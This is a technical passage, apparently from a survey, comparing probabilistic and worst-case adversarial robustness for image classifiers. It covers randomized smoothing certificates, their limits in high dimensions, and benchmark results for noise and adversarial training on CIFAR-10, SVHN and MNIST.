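The gap disappears if the classes are far enough apart that some member of H has no errors in the shell. Ashtiani and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Yang and colleagues, which found evidence that the real datasets it examined are separable, so that some slowly changing classifier has low robust error on them. This evidence supports small tolerances, but the benchmark counts only classifiers in H, and the slowly changing classifier may not be in H. Ashtiani and colleagues also caution that a learner may not be able to find such a classifier even if it exists.

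### How little a random perturbation tests

Suppose an input with d = 3,072 values, the size of a small colour image, lies at distance r/10 from a flat decision boundary. An adversary can cross the boundary by moving the input straight towards it, using a tenth of the allowed radius r. A perturbation drawn uniformly from the ball of radius r crosses it with probability 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, so the ρ-probabilistic loss on this input is 0 for any practical ρ. It would take about 50 million random perturbations to have a 50% chance of crossing the boundary.

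A random perturbation of length at most r spreads over all 3,072 directions, and only one of them leads to the boundary. The squared shifts along the separate directions add up to at most r², so the typical shift in any one direction is about r/√3,072, or r/55. The boundary is 5.5 times as far away as that. Because the shift is nearly normally distributed, a random perturbation has only a tiny chance of moving the 5.5 standard deviations needed to reach the boundary. An adversary can reach it by putting the entire length into that one direction.

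| Distance to the boundary, as a share of r | Share of the ball beyond the boundary |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29% |
| 0.02 | 13% |
| 0.05 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.2 | 2 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| 0.5 | 10⁻¹⁹⁴ |

For ρ to guarantee that an adversary with half the budget fails, it would have to be about 10⁻¹⁹⁴, which is too small to check by sampling.

This also changes how to interpret the small drop in accuracy that Robey and colleagues prove in the Gaussian model. If both labels are equally likely, the same linear classifier is optimal for the ordinary, probabilistic and worst-case losses. With means at distance 2, r = 1, d = 3,072 and ρ = 0.01, the probabilistic loss is lower than the worst-case loss only because it counts 13.4% of inputs as robust although an adversary can change their predicted labels.

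The contrast between worst-case and random changes is sharper when every pixel value may change by up to 8 brightness levels. Suppose a classifier compares the average brightness of a small colour image with a cutoff, and an image's average is one level above it. An adversary can change the label by lowering every value by slightly more than one level. Independent random changes of up to 8 levels nearly cancel out, so the average changes with a standard deviation of only 0.083 levels. The cutoff is 12 standard deviations away, so random noise changes the label with probability about 10⁻³³.

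### Errors that cost nothing

A classifier can even mislabel the unaltered input without being penalized, if the mislabelled region containing the input is thin enough. To see whether this happens in trained networks, Bungert and colleagues took a network trained with the method of Robey and colleagues at ρ = 0.01, collected all the CIFAR-10 images it misclassified, and drew 100 random perturbations of each. For the vast majority of these images, the network misclassified all 100 perturbations, but for others it labelled most of them correctly, and for some of those, nearly all. Bungert and colleagues' corrected loss always counts a mislabelled unaltered input as an error, which rules out such points in theory. In practice the points still occurred, and they found no strong evidence that the correction made them rarer. They attribute this to the training algorithm, which estimates the tail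 average from a small number of random perturbations.

Their geometric view also gives a measure of how weak the probabilistic penalty is. The worst-case error equals the ordinary error plus the probability that a correctly labelled input lies within r of the decision boundary. For small r, the second term is roughly r times the length of the boundary, weighted by the density of data near it. So worst-case training is ordinary training with a penalty on long boundaries, especially those that run through dense data. Bungert and colleagues prove that the corrected probabilistic loss also penalizes the length of the boundary when the perturbations are small.

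Where the boundary is nearly flat, the corrected loss penalizes a correctly labelled input only if it lies within r_ρ of the boundary, a distance equal to 4.2% of r for d = 3,072 and ρ = 0.01. The tail average used in training also partially penalizes inputs slightly farther away, which makes it equivalent to penalizing a strip 4.8% of r wide. The push towards simpler boundaries is therefore about a twentieth as strong as in adversarial training at the same radius, where the strip has width r.

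The cutoff at ρ causes a separate problem when the balls around two differently labelled inputs overlap. Suppose the inputs are equally likely, and ρ is 0.9 times the share of each ball that lies in the overlap. A classifier can fill the overlap with thin stripes of the two labels, in about equal amounts. For each input, it then mislabels about half of the overlap, which is a smaller share of the ball than ρ, so its probabilistic error is 0. Against an adversary, every classifier has an error of at least 1/2, because either label for a point in the overlap is wrong for one of the inputs.

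The stripes can be arbitrarily thin, and as they get thinner they approach a uniform mixture of labels, which is no longer a classifier. For this reason, Bungert and colleagues could not prove that the ρ-loss always has a best classifier, except among soft classifiers, which output a number between 0 and 1 instead of a label. The tail average min(s/ρ, 1) always has a best classifier and also removes the incentive for stripes. In the example, splitting the overlap evenly gives each input a loss of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. Giving the whole overlap to one input results in a loss of 0 for that input and 1 for the other, for an average of 0.5. The lowest tail average is therefore 0.5, the same as the lowest worst-case error.

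### Turning random tests into protection

The volume comparison behind perturb-and-smooth leads from random perturbations back to an adversary. If a classifier fails on less than a fraction

(γ/(1+γ))^d / 3

of the ball of radius (1+γ)r, then its smoothed version is robust at radius r. Ruling out a failing share of this size with 95% confidence takes about three times its reciprocal in random tests without a single failure.

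| d | γ | Largest failing share allowed | Error-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 8.3% | 35 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.03% | 9,200 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 230 billion |
| 3,072 | 1 | 10⁻⁹²⁵ | out of reach |

A larger γ relaxes the condition. At γ = d the allowed share is at least 12% in every dimension, since (1 + 1/d)^d is below e. But the random tests must then come from a ball d + 1 times as wide as the one the guarantee protects, or 3,073 times as wide for a small colour image.

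Comparing two large balls of equal radius R, one around x and one around the altered input z, gives a better result. If z is at distance r from x, about 0.4·√d·r/R of the second ball's volume lies outside the first, or 38% when R = √d·r. A classifier that fails on at most 11% of the ball around x therefore fails on at most 49% of the ball around z, so smoothing over balls of radius R gives z the correct label. For d = 3,072, the noise radius now has to be only 55 times the adversary's radius. The noise still has to be much larger than the perturbations it protects against, whereas the ρ-loss draws its noise from the adversary's own ball.

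### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, made this kind of argument exact for Gaussian noise. Their method starts from any classifier f, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g labels x with whatever label f gives most often when normal noise with standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate of x. If f returns the most common label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, then g gives the same label to every point within Euclidean distance

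R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

of x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With two labels this is σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

The proof for two labels asks how low the probability of the winning label can fall when an adversary shifts x by a vector of length s. Among all base classifiers that return this label with probability p_A at x, the worst one is linear, with its boundary at a right angle to the shift. For that classifier the probability after the shift is

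Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ),

which stays above 1/2 exactly when s is below σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). Since the worst case is an actual classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A alone. Earlier certificates came from differential privacy and from Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, but *Position* (2025) finds the worst-case argument the most effective.

The formula gives the correct radius for the flat boundary at distance r/10. Gaussian noise leaves the input on the correct side with probability Φ(r/(10σ)), so the certified radius is r/10 for every σ. But a low probabilistic loss can certify only a small radius. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with typical length r, so that σ = r/√d, and f fails on 1% of the draws. The certified radius is then 2.33·r/√d, which is 4.2% of r for d = 3,072. To certify a radius of r with this noise, f would have to fail on fewer than one draw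 in 10⁶⁶⁹.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that smoothing works with any classifier without modification because the radius depends only on these probabilities. The certificate covers only g, so f may still mislabel x or points very close to it. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026), which extends smoothing to other kinds of predictors, lists this as a key limitation, since users cannot smooth a predictor whose outputs must stay the same, such as a physics simulation.

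Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most likely label and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on its probability, which leaves at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound stays below 1, so the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds.

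Prediction without a certificate takes much less compute. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds but abstained on 12% of the images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An adversary who stays within the certified radius cannot change g's label but can push the vote so close to a tie that the sampled version often abstains.

*LipNeXt* (2026), which builds networks with deterministic certificates, makes two objections to randomized smoothing. The first is that even a failure rate below 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses. This objection is less serious, because the failure probability falls exponentially with the number of samples. When the network classifies every sample the same way, doubling the number of samples lowers the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million at the same certified radius. The second objection is that each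 certificate takes thousands or tens of thousands of runs of the network, and the basic method offers no remedy except more computing power.

The certified radii are also small. Cohen and colleagues scale pixel values from 0 to 1, so a perturbation of length 1 could change 1,000 values by 8 brightness levels each.

| Noise σ | Accuracy without an adversary | Certified radius | Images certified |
|---|---|---|---|
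| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 2 | 19% |
| 1 | 44% | 3 | 12% |

An ImageNet photograph of the usual size has 150,528 values. Changing each by 8 levels gives a perturbation of length 12.2, four times the largest radius in the table.

### When the adversary may change every pixel

Many attacks limit the change to each pixel value instead of the total length of the perturbation. Changing d values by b each gives a perturbation of length b√d, so a Euclidean certificate of radius R protects against changes of only R/√d per value. To certify changes of 8 levels per value (0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1) with p_A = 0.99, σ must be 0.75 for a small colour image. For a photograph of ImageNet size it must be 5.2, more than five times the distance between black and white.

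Other kinds of noise do not avoid this limit. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, prove that for noise that is independent and identically distributed across coordinates, with standard deviation σ, the certifiable change per value shrinks at least as fast as σ/√d. Their proof uses a base classifier that sums all the coordinates. The noise moves the sum by about σ√d, and an adversary who changes every coordinate by b moves it by b·d, so the noise can hide the adversary's change only if b is at most of order σ/√d.

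When smoothing uses noise drawn uniformly from −b to b in each of d coordinates, the certifiable change is less than 2b/d, even if the base classifier is right on every draw. Robey and colleagues use this noise in their experiments, with b equal to 8 levels for colour images. In a small colour image, smoothing with this noise can therefore certify changes of at most about 0.005 levels per value.

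Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the noise is independent across pixels. Smoothing protects every base classifier against a shift v only if the noise has almost the same distribution with and without v added, because a base classifier that could tell the two apart would change its vote. To protect against every shift of up to b per pixel, the noise variance must grow in proportion to d in at least 99% of the pixels. They conclude that Gaussian smoothing followed by division by √d is nearly the best that random smoothing can do.

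They expect this noise to drown the image in high dimensions, but Cohen and colleagues observe that a high-resolution image stays recognizable at noise levels that would destroy a small one. Averaging blocks of 7 × 7 pixels turns a 224 × 224 photograph into a 32 × 32 image and divides the noise by 7. A photograph with noise of 5.2 therefore contains at least as much information as its small version with noise of 0.75. Higher resolution alone does not make the problem worse, but the small image's noise is already severe, at three quarters of the full brightness range.

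These limits apply to guarantees that hold for every base classifier with the same vote shares. A particular smoothed network may resist larger changes, but proving this requires information about the network beyond its votes under noise.

### When nobody is trying to cause an error

Supporters of probabilistic robustness reply that much of the variation a classifier encounters is not adversarial. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites both natural sources, such as sensor noise, and unsophisticated attackers who try random noise instead of searching for a weak spot.

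The argument for tolerating rare errors is convincing for sensor noise if its distribution is known. A factory camera that photographs parts under fixed lighting has no opponent, and its operator needs to know how often noise will cause an error. The worst-case loss does not measure this, since it treats an error with probability 10⁻³³ like one with probability 1/2. The argument is not convincing for spam filters, malware detectors or face recognition at a locked door, where someone gains from an error and can search for it.

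Guessing at random is a weaker attack than searching for the worst case, but an attacker can repeat it. If a classifier fails on 1% of the perturbations of an input, 100 independent random tries find a failure with probability 63%, and 500 tries with probability 99.3%. To protect against such an attacker, ρ, the fraction of perturbations on which the classifier is allowed to fail, has to be well below one divided by the number of tries the attacker can make. Natural noise that recurs also causes repeated failures. If a camera takes 30 pictures a second of a scene and the classifier fails on 1% of them, the classifier makes about 18 errors a minute.

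Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object that the tolerance level ρ is an extra parameter that needs its own justification, and that nobody can verify from a finite sample whether the failing share is below it. Testers therefore have to add a confidence level, which makes the result harder to interpret. Justifying ρ is the more serious problem, because testers can still get a useful bound from a finite sample. If 299 random perturbations produce no errors, the failing share is below 1% with 95% confidence. A bound of one in a million takes about 3 million perturbations.

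A tester also has to know which noise distribution to sample from. Wang and colleagues point out that every earlier method for measuring probabilistic robustness assumes a fixed distribution, usually uniform or Gaussian, although the real one is rarely known. Camera noise, for example, may be stronger in dark regions, and motion blur depends on how fast an object moves. For the classifier that compares average brightness with a cutoff, independent noise of up to 8 levels per value almost never changes the label, but lowering all values by two levels always does. Slightly dimmer light can cause that drop without an attacker.

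To fix this, they measure the lowest accuracy over a set of possible noise distributions. They search for the worst distribution by fitting a mixture of Gaussians, whose parameters a small neural network can adjust to each input. The minimum lies between the worst-case accuracy and the accuracy under any single distribution in the set. It equals the worst-case accuracy if the set contains every distribution on the perturbation set, including those that put all their weight on one point. The protection therefore depends on which distributions the tester rules out, and ruling any out requires evidence about the sensor or the surroundings in which the classifier will work.

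## How trained networks fare under random and worst-case perturbations

Probabilistic training gives up the guarantee against an adversary. In experiments on image networks, how much accuracy it gains in return depends heavily on how the experimenters count errors.

### The first comparison

In 2022, Robey and colleagues tested their tail-average method on the image datasets CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and MNIST (handwritten digits). Each pixel value could change by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels on the first two, and by up to 0.3 of the full range on MNIST, which is an easier task.

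Each network has three reported accuracies. Clean accuracy is measured on unaltered images. Accuracy under attack is measured on images altered by projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes each image in small steps that raise the network's loss, while keeping the total change within the permitted range. Probabilistic accuracy at level ρ is the share of images that the network labels correctly under at least a fraction 1 − ρ of 100 uniform random perturbations, so it estimates one minus the probabilistic error.

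| Images | Training | Clean | Under PGD attack | Probabilistic, ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.4% | 1.3% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise added | 94.2% | 1.1% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 84.4% | 47.1% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tail average | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 94.4% | 2.7% | 89.4% |
| SVHN | Random noise added | 94.7% | 2.1% | 89.9% |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 91.2% | 44.9% | 83.8% |
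| SVHN | Tail average | 95.0% | 3.1% | 91.7% |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.0% | 96.7% |
| MNIST | Random noise added | 99.4% | 5.2% | 97.3% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 99.2% | 94.5% | 98.3% |
| MNIST | Tail average | 99.3% | 26.0% | 98.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the tail average lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points and raised probabilistic accuracy by 9.4 points compared with ordinary training. DALE, an adversarial method, was the best of the other methods tested, with 82.9% probabilistic accuracy. Rice and colleagues' norm method did worse than ordinary training, with 85.1% clean and 74.8% probabilistic accuracy.

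The same network labelled only 0.7% of the images correctly under attack, fewer than the ordinary network did, even though it withstood 99% of the sampled noise on nearly nine images in ten. On MNIST, the tail average scored 0.2 points higher than adversarial training on the probabilistic measure but 68 points lower under attack.

### Adversarial training on a common benchmark

By 2025 the main question was whether robustness to random perturbations required a special method. Zhang and colleagues trained 229 networks on seven image datasets, using 13 training methods, and concluded that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free".

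The next table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the same limit of 8 levels. AutoAttack is a standard suite of strong attacks. KL-PGD is their own variant of adversarial training, which looks for the perturbation that changes the network's output probabilities most. AT-PR is the slow method that runs several attacks on each image.

| Training | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Correctly labelled images that pass, ρ = 0.01 | All images that pass |
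|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| One random perturbation per image | 94.2% | 0% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| Tail average | 89.9% | 0% | 92.6% | 83.2% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 98.0% | 82.2% |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.6% | 44.8% | 98.1% | 85.9% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 98.2% | 84.8% |

Zhang and colleagues report the fourth column, which excludes every image that the network mislabels before any perturbation. They argue that a network should get no credit for consistently mislabeling an image, and they criticize Robey and colleagues' code for including such images. But the 2022 definition counts a consistently mislabeled image as a failure. No network in the 2022 tables has a probabilistic accuracy higher than its clean accuracy, which fits that definition.

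Leaving out misclassified images favours adversarial training, because the PGD-trained network misclassifies 16% of images before any perturbation. The last column includes them by multiplying clean accuracy by the share of correctly classified images that pass, which gives a slight underestimate because a few misclassified images would also pass. On all images, training on one random perturbation per image ranks first and PGD adversarial training ranks last, below ordinary training. Adversarial training makes predictions very stable, but it lowers clean accuracy by about 11 points, and at this noise level the loss is larger than the gain.

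The two studies also disagree about the simpler methods. On CIFAR-10, adding random noise gave no benefit in 2022 and a clear one in 2025, while the tail average was 88.6% in 2022 and 83.2% in 2025. Both studies used a ResNet-18, with 20 random perturbations per image for the tail average, so the differences probably come from other training settings. These differences are as large as the advantage Robey and colleagues reported for their method.

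In the 2025 tests, the tail-average network had 33.5% accuracy against 20 steps of PGD but 0% against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which directly raises the score of a wrong label above that of the right one. An attack can miss errors that exist, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. The 26% on MNIST in 2022 came from PGD alone and may be too high for the same reason.

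### Stronger noise and larger networks

Adversarial training looks better when the test noise is stronger than the perturbations used in training, which were at most 8 levels for every method. The table shows the share of correct labels over all images and random perturbations, again calculated from Zhang and colleagues' figures.

| Training | Noise up to 8 levels | Up to 20 levels | Up to 31 levels |
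|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.2% | 85.7% | 82.9% |

The PGD-trained network loses only 4 points as the noise grows almost fourfold. Even at 31 levels, it does no better than a network trained on Gaussian noise, although a KL-PGD-trained network does. When the test noise is Gaussian, PGD training overtakes Gaussian-noise training at about 26 levels.

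Large pre-trained networks have less to gain from any of these methods. For the largest vision transformer in the benchmark, ordinary training gave 98.5% clean accuracy, and about 95% of all images passed at ρ = 0.01. Noise training raised this pass rate to 96%, and PGD training lowered it to 86.5%. PGD training also took 950 seconds per epoch instead of 82. Of the three, only PGD training gave any protection against AutoAttack, with 43% accuracy.

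The benchmark also compared accuracy on training images with accuracy on new ones. Under attack, the PGD-trained ResNet-18 was 25 points more accurate on its training images than on new ones, and the largest transformer was 52 points more accurate. Under random noise, the gap was 11 points for the same ResNet-18 and about 5 for the noise-trained network.

Zhang and colleagues explain the difference with a bound on how much one training example can change the result of gradient descent. For adversarial training, the bound has a term that does not shrink as the sample grows, because the worst perturbation can change abruptly when the weights change slightly. The bound for the tail average has no such term. This agrees with the measurements, but an upper bound that stays large does not prove that the gap stays large too.

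### A 2026 method that gives up worst-case accuracy

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* tries to improve adversarial training for random noise. For each image it creates one altered copy through a series of gradient steps with added noise. The steps raise the loss while a penalty on distance pulls the copy back towards the original. The network then trains on these copies, each with a weight proportional to

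exp(−β · loss),

so that the most extreme failures count for less.

The paper derives the method from a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, stated in terms of the divergence between two distributions. Most of the terms cancel, and what remains is a simple inequality. If the network mislabels a perturbed image, it gives the correct label a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69. By Markov's inequality, the failing share s of the perturbations therefore satisfies

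s ≤ (average loss under the noise) / ln 2.

Improving this bound means lowering the average loss on random noise, which ordinary noise training already does. The paper proves that its weighted gradient approaches that of noise training as the number of altered copies per image grows.

In practice the method uses one copy per image, and the suggested β is 0.001. At that value, a copy with a loss of 10 gets only 1% less weight than a copy with a loss of 0. The training is therefore close to unweighted adversarial training with a milder attack, and its results are similar.

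| Network and images | Training | Clean | Under PGD attack | Correct under noise, scale 0.1 | Scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial (PGD) | 82.0% | 45.8% | 95.3% | 77.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Probabilistic adversarial | 82.4% | 32.5% | 95.5% | 80.6% |
| WRN-50-2, CIFAR-100 | Adversarial (PGD) | 49.6% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 59.0% |
| WRN-50-2, CIFAR-100 | Probabilistic adversarial | 50.0% | 17.3% | 92.3% | 67.1% |

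CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, and WRN-50-2 is a larger network. The figures under noise must again leave out images the network misclassifies without noise, since they reach 92% for a network with 50% clean accuracy. The method gains 0.2 points under the weaker noise and 4 to 8 points under the stronger noise, but loses 7 to 13 points under attack.

The comparison does not include a network trained on plain random noise, which is the obvious baseline given the derivation. The role of the weights is also in doubt. Removing them lowered accuracy at scale 0.2 from 67.1% to 64.0% for the WRN-50-2 on CIFAR-100, but left it unchanged at 59.8% for the ResNet-18. Weights that differ by 1% or less are unlikely to add 3 points of accuracy, and ordinary variation between training runs could explain the difference.

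### Measuring a small failing share

Robey and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both test each image with 100 random perturbations. At ρ = 0.01, an image passes if the network mislabels at most one of them. An image still passes 40% of the time when the network's true error rate on its perturbations is 2%, twice the limit, and fails 9% of the time when that rate is 0.5%.

Mu and Lim criticize this estimate as too noisy near the cutoff and replace it with an exact binomial test. By their sample-size formula, with a 5% chance of error in each direction, distinguishing a failing share of 0.5% from the limit of 1% takes about 3,100 perturbations, and distinguishing 0.9% from 1% takes about 100,000. If the failing share is exactly 1%, no number is enough. Their objection that finite samples cannot verify probabilistic robustness is therefore correct for images near the cutoff, but a tester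 can decide whether most other images pass with a moderate number of samples.

One proposal avoids the cutoff by reporting the probability that the network correctly labels a random perturbation of a random image. A finite sample gives an unbiased estimate of this probability. But it equals one minus the average-case error, so it does not show whether the failures are spread thinly over all images or concentrated in a few.

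A hundred perturbations are also too few to measure accuracy at very small values of ρ, where the ranking of the training methods has to change. As ρ goes to zero, probabilistic accuracy falls towards worst-case accuracy, which is near 0% for the noise-trained ResNet-18 and may be as high as 46% for the PGD-trained one. None of these studies measures the value of ρ at which the ranking changes.

Multilevel splitting can estimate failing shares that are far too small for direct sampling. Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described the idea in 1951, and Stefan Webb and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2019. It tracks the margin, which is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one, so a margin of 0 or more means an error. A simple version works as follows:

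1. Draw 1,000 random perturbations and compute the margin of each.
2. Keep the 100 with the highest margins, and use the lowest of these as the new level.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again. Move each copy by small random steps that follow the noise distribution but never take the margin below the level.
4. Repeat until the level reaches 0, then multiply the shares that survived each round.

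If ten rounds each keep a tenth of the perturbations, the failing share is 10⁻¹⁰. With ideal mixing, estimating this share with a typical relative error of about 30% takes 10,000 perturbations, plus the random steps in between. Direct sampling would need about 100 billion for the same accuracy. The method works well for cases like the flat boundary at distance r/10, where the margin rises steadily towards the failures. It can miss a small pocket of failures if the margin doesn't rise around it, and the estimate is then too low. Later estimators use the network's gradients to find failures with fewer evaluations.

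### When nobody knows the noise distribution

All these estimates assume a known noise distribution, whereas Wang and colleagues fit a mixture of Gaussians to find the worst distribution. A small network sets the mixture's parameters from features of the image and its label. The method draws a low-resolution perturbation from the mixture, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image and squeezes it into the permitted range. Gradient descent trains the small network to reduce the classifier's margin for the correct label on the training images. Wang and colleagues then freeze the small network, draw new perturbations for new images and measure how often the classifier is correct.

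The table gives the share of correct labels for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, counting only images that the network labels correctly without noise.

| Largest change per pixel value | Uniform noise | Learned noise | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 levels | 99.7% | 96.8% | 34.9% |
| 8 levels | 99.3% | 91.0% | 6.3% |
| 16 levels | 97.3% | 76.3% | 0.05% |

At 16 levels, the failure rate is under 3% for uniform noise but 24% for another distribution within the same limits. This is probably partly because the second distribution's enlarged perturbations shift neighbouring pixels together, so their effects do not average out as those of independent noise do.

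Wang and colleagues call the estimate conservative, which is true compared with uniform noise. It is not a guaranteed lower limit, because the search may miss the worst distribution, as it did in their own experiments. A distribution that can depend on both the image and its label should cause at least as many errors as one that depends on the label alone, since it can always ignore the image. But with seven mixture components, the label-only version reduced accuracy to 64.9% and the more flexible one only to 76.3%. With features from a different network, the second figure was as high as 86.4%. A tester should therefore run several versions and report the lowest result.

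### Votes and tolerant learners

None of these comparisons includes a bagged vote of adversarially trained networks or a learner that trains at a larger radius and then smooths its output. They therefore cannot show whether these theoretical remedies for worst-case learning reduce the 25-point gap between training images and new ones.

A first experiment would be to train ten networks adversarially on random halves of the CIFAR-10 training images and attack them in two ways on new images. Attacking each network separately gives P from the analysis of bagging, the average share of networks that fail somewhere in U(x). Searching for a single perturbation that fools as many of the ten as possible gives Q. A vote among the networks should help much only if Q is far smaller than P.

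The vote uses ten times as much computation per prediction as a single network, so a fair comparison should also include one network of ten times the size and a vote of ten networks trained on the full data from different starting weights. The second control would show whether any gain comes from training on random halves of the data or from averaging.

Researchers could test tolerance with a smaller experiment. They would train one network adversarially at 8 levels and another at 10 (γ = 0.25), then attack both at 8. They would then attack the second network again with its output smoothed over random changes of up to 2 levels, using an attack that accounts for the smoothing. If smoothing makes no difference, the network's errors are probably not the thin, isolated kind that make proper learning fail in the theorems.
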